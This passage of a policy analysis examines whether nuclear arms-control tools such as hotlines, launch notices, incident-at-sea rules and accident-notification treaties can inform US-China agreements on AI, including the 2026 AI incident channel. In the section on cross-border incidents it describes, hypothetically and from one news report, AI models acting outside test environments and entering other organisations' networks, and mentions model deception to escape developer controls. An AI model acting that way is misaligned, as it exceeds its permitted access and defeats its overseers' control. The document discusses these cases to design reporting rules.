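A further doubt is that nuclear history is a single case and AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, reports the common objections that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that governments have no shared experience of its dangers comparable to Hiroshima. The review argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, help identify approaches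 that will not work, and make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to premise 1, which assumes that what helped to control weapons will also help to control AI. That assumption is most convincing where there is a clear reason for it. For example, whatever the technology, a state will hesitate to give up something valuable if it cannot tell whether its rival has done the same. The cases support a few general expectations like this one, but they are not enough to calculate the odds that a particular AI agreement will succeed.

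### Conditions that policy can change

Premise 2 is largely correct. Militaries expect AI to be very valuable, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Scharre and Lamberth note that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. Verification is difficult because a missile with advanced software can look identical to one without it, and a state could change the software as soon as inspectors left.

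But frontier AI meets one condition better than AI in general does, which is that only a few countries need to join. Scharre and Lamberth expected an AI agreement to need many countries because AI is so widely available, but most frontier computing power is in the United States and China.

Lamberth and Scharre also changed their view of computing hardware. In 2022 they listed limits on hardware as one option among several, and they were unsure whether large-scale computing was worth its cost to AI labs. A year later they called hardware "an especially valuable point of control", because chips are physical objects and the leading models need thousands of them. They warned that better algorithms would weaken this control. Between 2012 and 2021, for example, the compute needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months.

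By Vermeer's reasoning, this dependence on hardware could even favor an ambitious agreement. He suggests that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to build and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training a frontier model fits this description fairly well. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain would be closer to genetic engineering.

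The novelty of AI can also make agreement easier or harder. States can find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it, as they did with blinding lasers and with nuclear weapons on the seabed. But they may refuse to give up something whose value they do not yet know, and they often misjudge how it will develop. Scharre and Lamberth think early rules work better when they concern a weapon's intended purpose than when they specify technical details. That counts against a compute cap, which depends on a technical threshold.

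Negotiators can also make an agreement easier to verify. In talks on intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. US officials eventually realized that they could not accept such inspections of their own sites. When talks resumed, they proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that inspections might embarrass their military but would not weaken it much, and the talks produced the 1987 treaty.

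For AI, the equivalent might be hardware that proves how much computation a training run used without disclosing how the run worked. According to Daley, researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole regime against a hostile state.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose more risk in countries where the military owns the sites and the government is secretive than in countries where civilian companies own them and the press reports freely. Private ownership of data centers should therefore help, although many of the machines in them also do national security work. Because of its secrecy, China may find inspections harder to accept than the United States would.

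Governments may also become more willing to accept the burdens of verification. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker expects AI treaties to face problems much like those of nuclear arms control, including protecting secrets and counting dual-use items across a whole country. Baker suggests that states are less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI because they give AI security a low priority, but that this could change as the risks become more pressing. The conditions that frontier AI lacks are therefore a reason to invest in verification as well as to accept more modest agreements in the meantime.

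### What modest agreements need

The evidence for premise 3 is indirect. All 44 entries in Scharre and Lamberth's table ban, limit or restrict something, and none is an agreement only to talk, notify, share or standardize. Vaynman and Volpe also studied attempts to limit arms. This research can suggest what ambitious agreements need, but the claim that modest ones need less is an inference from it.

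For a hotline, which two governments can set up with almost nothing to verify, the inference is a strong one.

The argument for modest agreements is much weaker when an agreement relies on information a state would rather keep secret. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Neither would have to cancel or shrink a run. But to trust the declarations, each might need to know how many chips the other had, how they were connected and what they were being used for. That could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do secret work.

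Better monitoring technology would not necessarily solve this problem. Software that detects an undeclared training run could also extract secrets from the data a state hands over. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears this shares less, and its rival, now less certain that the state is complying, demands more access. A country that expected a lasting lead from its next model might not want to give any warning.

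Modest agreements can also be less clear than ambitious ones. A complete ban on using a weapon is easy to understand, while a duty to report serious AI incidents requires states to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

Modest agreements may also attract less political support. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful arms limits have served several purposes at once. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, appealed to people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side. A hotline can improve stability, but it offers little to officials who mainly want fewer weapons or a lead over a rival.

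Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to work out how to enforce it. The planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents suggests that both governments are willing to accept at least an undemanding agreement.

Premises 3 and 4 are therefore most convincing for agreements that require little restraint and little disclosure. A notification agreement that depends on monitoring could be as hard to agree on as some limits on AI.

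Premise 5 does not follow from this. In the illustration, the state accepted accident reporting because the burden was small, even though the benefit was also small. Such an agreement would have a larger benefit if it prevented a disaster or made a stronger agreement possible later. Scharre and Lamberth hope that small steps will lead to larger ones, but their historical examples are mostly of bans and limits that led to further ones.

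## Hotlines and other confidence-building measures

A hotline is one of several kinds of confidence-building measure. These measures leave a state's weapons in place but change what the other side knows about them, in order to reduce suspicion of an attack. Arms limits, by contrast, change what a state could do in a war. Accident notification also provides information, but mainly so that other states can protect themselves. People downwind of a damaged reactor, for example, need to know about the fallout even if nobody suspects an attack.

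The category of confidence-building measures has no sharp boundaries. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) distinguish additive measures, in which states adopt new procedures, from restrictive ones, in which they limit some of their behavior. They also write that confidence-building measures require little trust, have no legal force and are easy to revoke in protest at a rival's actions. This description fits recent proposals better than the Cold War, when several of the main measures were binding agreements.

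### Accidents that look like attacks

Many ordinary military activities resemble the start of an attack. A missile test looks much like the launch of an armed missile on an early-warning satellite's sensors, and a large exercise can involve the same movements as an invasion. The government watching may have only minutes to decide which it is seeing. The other government can give advance notice that the activity is harmless, or its leader can use a hotline to explain it afterwards.

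Announcing missile tests in advance can prevent many false alarms, but it can also backfire by making unannounced launches look more suspicious. As an invented example, suppose that over many years a country's radar detects 1,000 launches by a rival, of which 999 are tests and one is an attack. Without notices, each launch has a 0.1 percent chance of being the attack. If the rival announces 95 percent of its tests, radar crews can set aside about 949 launches, which leaves 50 unannounced tests and the attack. There are far fewer false alarms, but an unannounced launch now has a 2 percent chance of being the attack, about 20 times higher than before.

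A launch notice that doesn't reach the right people can be dangerous. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a scientific rocket off Norway that looked like a submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never got to the radar crews.

### The American-Soviet measures

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders' messages traveled. It used teletype machines rather than telephones, linked by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The American terminal was in the Pentagon. Each government wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of an interpreter's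 mistake. The operators tested the line every hour.

The two sides encrypted the messages with a commercially available system, so neither had to reveal its own codes. This is a small example of designing an agreement to avoid the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward the scene and used the hotline to explain why to Kosygin. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have taken the aircraft for an American intervention in the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance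 in Syria, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

The two governments used the line again in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, with less obvious benefit. In the most alarming message of that crisis, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev raised the possibility of sending troops unilaterally. That message came through the Soviet ambassador in Washington rather than over the hotline, and the United States put its forces on alert worldwide. A hotline also doesn't ensure that messages are truthful. When President Carter used it in 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, a claim Carter publicly called inaccurate.

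In the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971, which supplemented the hotline, each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or any unidentified objects on its warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each would also announce in advance any missile launch that went beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

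The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more frequent problem. American and Soviet ships followed each other closely and sometimes tried to force each other off course. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The agreement prohibited ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights onto their bridges. It also required surveillance ships to keep a safe distance and banned aerobatics over ships. The Soviet navy wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy refused, so the text left the distance to commanders' judgment. The rules did not apply to submerged submarines.

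Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the past year's incidents. A commonly cited American estimate is that incidents fell from over 100 a year in the late 1960s to around 40 a year after the agreement. These figures are rough, and relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline. But the navies kept using it when relations worsened after 1979, which suggests that it did more than reflect better relations.

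In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defense ministry. Staff at the centers work around the clock to exchange routine notices, while urgent messages between leaders go over the hotline. A 1988 agreement then required at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue these notices even though it had suspended its participation in New START. As Shoker and colleagues point out, American officials worried about nuclear escalation in Ukraine could at least see that Russia was still sharing launch information.

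### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have also set up hotlines, with much worse results. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours, Chinese officials did not answer calls from American diplomats. A direct line had connected the two presidents since 1998, but the militaries did not get one until 2008.

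A military line did not solve the problem. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs. China declined and later said that the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for talking. China had already suspended several regular military meetings to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House.

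Rules of conduct worked little better. In 2014 the American and Chinese defense ministries agreed on rules for encounters at sea that resemble those of 1972, and a year later they added rules for aircraft. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between late 2021 and late 2023, more than in the previous decade. This is an American count, but it suggests that good rules are not enough to prevent dangerous encounters.

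The Soviet arrangements may have worked better for several reasons, the most important probably being that the risks were more equal. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other around the world, and either navy could lose a ship. American aircraft and ships patrol near China's coast far more often than Chinese forces patrol near America's. Chinese officials have long suspected that safety measures mainly make these patrols less risky for the United States. If China wants the patrols to stop, it has some reason to leave Washington uncertain about how it will react.

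The technology mattered too, because a teletype message, unlike a telephone call, arrives even if no one is willing to answer. Chinese officers may also be unwilling to speak before their political leaders have settled on a position. A written channel would not force them to respond, but it would deliver the other side's explanation while they waited.

Finally, the American-Soviet arrangements became routine. Operators tested the line hourly and naval officers met yearly, so using either channel did not look like a concession. Beijing, by contrast, has treated military contact partly as something to withdraw when displeased. The two histories don't show which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that a new line will be of little use if one government sees answering it as a favor.

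### The pledges on human control

The first attempts to apply confidence-building measures to AI have been statements about which decisions machines will not make. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on the need to "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House announcement quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that China had been reluctant to make such a declaration.

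The pledge probably changed no plans. The Biden administration had already prohibited the use of AI to get around existing launch protocols. The Edge Singapore reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the agreement did not come from a fear that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. He called human control "a good place to start." The pledge also doesn't address much of the problem, since a human could make the final decision while relying on AI to judge whether an attack was under way.

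The understanding of November 2026 is broader but less clear. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, contains two versions. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should start without a human involved. The difference matters because some ship defenses can already fire at incoming missiles without a separate human decision for each shot. The first version might rule that out, but the second almost certainly would not.

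China's official account of the meeting contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control." The passage does not mention military decisions, and it reports the idea as Xi's statement, not as an agreement between the two leaders.

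"Involved" is also weaker than "control." A commander who approves a plan in the morning has been involved in every strike that software then selects that day, and so has an officer who accepts each recommendation within two seconds. Bessent's account doesn't define a major operation or specify whether it includes a large cyberattack. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

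Earlier confidence-building measures were often easy to check because the promised behavior was visible to the other side.

| Measure | What each side promises | How the other side could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | To keep a line working | Test messages go unanswered |
| 1971 accident measures | To guard against unauthorized use and report dangerous incidents | With difficulty, through its own intelligence |
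| 1972 Incidents at Sea | To avoid dangerous maneuvers | Crews see them |
| 1988 launch notices | To announce long-range missile launches | Satellites and radar detect the launch |
| 2024 pledge | To keep humans in control of nuclear use | No reliable way from outside |
| 2026 understanding | To involve humans in major military operations | No reliable way from outside |

A strike ordered by a person can look identical from the outside to one ordered by software. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to command systems, which are among the most secret things a military has. Even with that access, the inspector might not be able to tell how carefully a person had considered the decision.

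Still, a promise that nobody can check may be worth making if neither side wants to break it. The 1971 duty to guard against unauthorized launches was such a promise, since no leader wants a junior officer to start a nuclear war. The 2024 pledge is similar, because leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In conventional operations, however, requiring a person to approve each step could slow a military down in battle if AI can choose targets faster than people can. The 2026 understanding is therefore either deeper than the 2024 pledge and harder to rely on, or so loosely worded that it constrains nobody.

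American policy is compatible with the looser reading. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's June memorandum combines a push for faster adoption with orders to keep AI systems controllable and lines of accountability clear.

Shoker and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI, suggest that governments give rivals more evidence by exchanging test results. These would come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm, and from evaluations that measure what it can do. They argue that sharing results reveals less about how a model works than giving access to its design would. A state that had already disclosed a flaw would also be more believable if it later said an incident was a malfunction. They acknowledge that such tests show only part of what a model can do and that even allies hesitate to share information about military capabilities. The tests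 would also provide little evidence of whether a commander was following the pledge.

### The memorandum on military crisis communications

The two militaries are preparing a more conventional measure, a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to sign it "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments announced they would speed up this work. The separate channel for AI incidents was part of the same summit, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident.

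U.S. and Chinese military officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that a Chinese defense spokesman said they had talked about avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions the memorandum.

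Disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, according to a *South China Morning Post* story summarized in Церковный's (2026) Russian magazine article, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*. The negotiators hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit. Xinhua's account of that summit mentions plans for an "action plan" on the wider relationship but does not mention a signing.

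If the two sides conclude the memorandum, its terms will matter more than the fact that they signed it. A duty to acknowledge messages within a set time, regular tests, and a written channel would each directly address the failures of 2001 and 2023, while another telephone number would not.

### Talk in place of restraint

Critics object that measures like these let governments appear to be managing a danger while they continue to add to it. Cold War history offers some support for this. Between 1963, when the hotline opened, and 1972, when SALT I was concluded, the Soviet force of intercontinental missiles grew from roughly 100 to about 1,500. Some American officials also seem to value talks on AI partly because they impose no limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue in September 2026 but said that it must not "drift toward global governance," as Stan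 reports. And if a hotline makes close encounters safer, a government may accept more of them. China makes roughly this complaint about American patrols.

But the hotline was meant to make accidental war less likely, which is a danger at any size of arsenal, not to reduce the number of missiles. Giving up a crisis line for AI would not produce a cap if the real obstacle is competition. According to Geopolitechs, Trump told Fox News in May 2026 that it was hard to put guardrails on AI while the two countries were competing. The American-Soviet measures also did not prevent stronger ones. The 1971 accident agreement came out of the same negotiations that produced SALT I eight months later.

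The objection is stronger for frontier AI than it was for missiles, because fewer of the dangers come from misreading a rival. A crisis line could stop a malfunctioning military system from starting a war, and that alone would justify its small cost. It would help much less if a company lost control of a model or a criminal used one to build a weapon, because both governments might understand each other perfectly and still be unable to stop the harm.

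## Notifying other states of accidents and AI incidents

If a company loses control of a model, people in other countries may still be able to protect themselves, but only if someone warns them in time. For example, a bank can change its passwords, and a hospital can take a server offline.

A rule that requires states to give such warnings has six elements:

- The trigger is the kind of event that calls for a notice.
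- The deadline is how soon the notice must go out.
- The content is what the notice must contain.
- The recipient is the office or government that gets it.
- Confidentiality rules limit what the recipient may do with it.
- The last element is what follows if a state stays silent.

### Nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and air crashes

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It requires notice only when an accident meets three conditions. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant or a waste store. It must release radioactive material or be likely to. The release must also cross a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for radiation safety in another state. An accident that could not affect another state would require no notice, even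 if it killed many people at home. The state responsible for the facility decides whether the accident meets these conditions.

The list covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes the reactors in submarines, but it omits nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report other nuclear accidents, so reporting weapons accidents is voluntary. The five recognized nuclear powers said in 1986 that they intended to report them anyway. A military exemption would leave a bigger gap in an AI agreement, because armed forces and businesses use the same models. A government could treat an incident as exempt just because a defense ministry was one of the model's customers.

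The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after SARS, have a more precise trigger. National officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and, if it qualifies, another 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, or it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, must always be reported.

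The regulations also deal better with states that fail to report. WHO may act on news stories, doctors' messages or other governments' reports, and ask the state concerned to confirm them. The state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's offer to work together, WHO may tell other governments what it knows.

In civil aviation, the country where a plane crashes must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. Unless the aircraft is small, it must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It must send the notice without waiting for missing details. The rules also cover serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened. They state that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame.

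| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Air accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that could affect safety in another state | Two positive answers out of four, or a listed disease | Death, serious injury, major damage or a narrow escape |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | The minimum of delay |
| Content | Time, place and nature, then whatever helps others protect people | Cases, deaths, laboratory results and conditions affecting spread | Aircraft, operator, location, casualties and damage |
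| Recipient | Affected states and the IAEA | WHO | States connected to the aircraft, and usually ICAO |
| Confidentiality | The sender may provide information in confidence | WHO generally withholds a notice from other states until certain conditions apply | Limits on releasing cockpit recordings and witness statements |
| Silence | Other states may ask questions, but there is no set penalty | WHO may use outside reports and request a reply | Crashes are hard to hide, and other states may restrict unsafe airlines |

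Aviation has a separate system for mistakes that caused no harm. In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such errors, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, although the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports. A similar body for AI could learn about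 failures that labs would not willingly describe to a regulator, let alone to a foreign government.

### Why notices come late or not at all

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported an accident. In November the Russian weather service published measurements showing that ruthenium levels near the Mayak nuclear plant, in the southern Urals, had risen to nearly a thousand times those of the previous month. The plant's owner denied that anything had happened there. A 2019 study by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, based on more than 1,300 measurements from many countries, placed the release in the southern Urals and linked it to the reprocessing of nuclear fuel. Russia has not accepted responsibility.

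Russia's silence may not have breached the 1986 convention, because the concentrations that reached other countries were harmless and Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for them. Other governments could not compel an explanation, even though their measurements pointed to the region. An AI incident could be even harder to trace, since no network of stations measures what models do.

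The health regulations worked better in the first weeks of COVID-19, but not well. Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual pneumonia cases in late December 2019, and WHO learned of them on December 31 from a notice on the city health commission's website and from other public reports. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on January 1 and received it on January 3, after the regulations' 24-hour deadline. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then or soon after, but the genome was not public until January 11, when a colleague of a scientist in Shanghai posted it with his permission. Chinese officials confirmed on January 20 that the virus was spreading between people.

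Some of the delay began below the national government. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues, and the city's mayor later said he could not release information without authorization. A duty on governments to notify other states won't work well if the people who have the facts are afraid to pass them upward. Engineers at an AI company may stay silent if they expect to lose their jobs for reporting an incident, and managers may do the same if they expect to lose customers.

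Prompt notice can also hurt the state that gives it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travelers from southern Africa. Its foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants. The health regulations require states that impose such restrictions to justify them to WHO, but set no penalty for failing to do so. Similarly, an AI company might have its models banned after it reports a fault that its competitors share but keep quiet about.

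### The US-China incident channel

The planned US-China channel is the first attempt by the two leading AI powers to tell each other about AI incidents. On September 20, 2026, at trade talks in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described the arrangement as communication rather than a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). American officials excluded export controls on AI chips from the discussion, although China has long wanted to reopen that issue. China's commerce ministry said the talks included the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

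Both governments announced an agreement after the summit that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, devotes three sentences to AI. The two sides would establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents."

The White House text is almost the same, but it replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The next exchange is promised "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text. The change of name could matter if the governments later disagree about whether the channel covers ordinary AI systems or only the most advanced ones.

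The two announcements settle very little about the six elements. They give "incidents" as the trigger but do not define the word, and neither includes Bessent's national security test. They contain no deadline, required content, named office, confidentiality rule or procedure for silence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

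The United States has agreed to more detailed channels before. In 2013 it and Russia agreed to send inquiries about cybersecurity incidents through their existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, so each side knew which office would receive a message, according to a White House statement archived by The American Presidency Project. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Russia about interference in the US election. The message reached the right office, but most of the interference had already happened.

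A 2015 agreement between the United States and China on malicious cyber activity went further by including a joint review of how promptly and how well each side had answered the other's requests. This was a mild way of dealing with unanswered requests. The White House text quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) also provides for a hotline and two meetings a year. The meetings continued in a new format under the first Trump administration but stopped after 2017, so even a fairly complete design did not keep the arrangement going when relations worsened.

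The November exchange was the obvious occasion to fill the gaps in the AI channel. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also said either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. But a week later the governments had still not said when the exchange would take place, who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

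It is uncertain whether the exchange took place at the summit. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement, the dialogue or the channel. A three-way meeting with President Putin the same day produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026). None of these accounts describes a meeting of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen or gives a threshold, a contact point or a deadline.

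MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the US-China dialogue on AI should remain an exchange between technical experts, perhaps with a commitment to contact each other when something urgent happens. They would leave red lines until the two sides trust each other more. They also report that at the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. A similar mismatch could undermine an alert about a malfunctioning model if it reached a diplomat who could not tell what it meant.

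Their caution makes sense for limits on AI models, which would require each side to give something up. But a reporting threshold restricts nobody's research, and without one each government will decide for itself what the other should have reported. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a government could misread a technical failure as an attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking. Regular test messages about minor incidents would build that habit and show whether the two sides mean the same thing by "incident."

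### Domestic rules and the OECD framework

A government can notify other governments only of incidents it knows about, and most of the first reports will have to come from companies. The European Union and some American states already require such reports, but the reports go to their own officials.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report can be brief, with more detail to follow.

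California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition is narrow, covering theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model only if they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model against its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours.

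These deadlines are long for an international warning. Under the health regulations, a government has at most three days to notify WHO after receiving an urgent report. A Californian lab could wait 15 days before telling the state, and the state has no duty to tell the Chinese government.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes an AI incident, in which an AI system leads to actual harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including the severity of the harm, the people affected and the system's task. The framework would help governments compare incidents, but it does not require them to report any, and China is not an OECD member. The US and China could still use the OECD's distinction to specify whether a notification channel between them should cover near misses.

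### A model in a foreign firm's systems

Suppose an American lab is testing an unreleased model. The lab learns from its logs that the model acted outside the test environment and entered the network of a logistics firm in China. The model read some internal files but, as far as the lab can tell, changed nothing and injured nobody. The lab has stopped it.

A cross-border AI incident is plausible. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

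The first three rows of the table apply the nuclear, health and aviation triggers by analogy, since none of those regimes covers AI.

| Rule | Would it require notice? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention | Probably, if the intrusion could still endanger the firm or others in China | China |
| Health regulations | Yes: the event is unexpected and has already crossed a border | An international body |
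| Aviation rules | No, unless serious damage was narrowly avoided | States connected to the incident |
| Bessent's proposal | Only if the governments regard it as a national security event | China |
| September 2026 announcements | Impossible to say, because they do not define an incident | China |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, within five days, if the code covers the unreleased model | EU AI Office |
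| California's law | No, unless the model deceived the lab in a way that made catastrophe more likely | California |
| OECD framework | No, because reporting is voluntary | Nobody in particular |

No AI rule already in force would clearly result in a warning to the Chinese firm. The lab might contact the firm directly, which would often be the fastest remedy. But the lab's lawyers could advise against admitting to what may be a crime in China.

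Suppose the firm also runs a port, and the intrusion stops the cranes for a day. The nuclear and aviation analogies would then support notice much more strongly, and officials in both capitals would probably see the incident as a security matter. California's definition might still not apply if nobody was hurt. The EU's two-day deadline might not apply either, because a port that reopens the next day has not suffered an irreversible disruption.

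Triggers based on harm keep out trivial reports, but they also delay the warning until the harm has happened, and a lab may be unable to tell at first whether a model left anything behind. The health regulations avoid this by using surprise and spread as criteria alongside severity. A US-Chinese rule could follow them by listing a few events that always require notice, with officials applying a more general test to everything else. Unauthorized activity by a model in the other country's systems would be a good candidate for the list.

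### What a notice gives away

The main objection to a notification rule is that a notice could help a rival. It might reveal that a model can break into a certain kind of network, that a lab's containment is weak, or that a widely used program has an unpatched flaw. Governments that already distrust each other will take this risk seriously. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe cybersecurity as a shared vulnerability where experts see room to cooperate, but they also report mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

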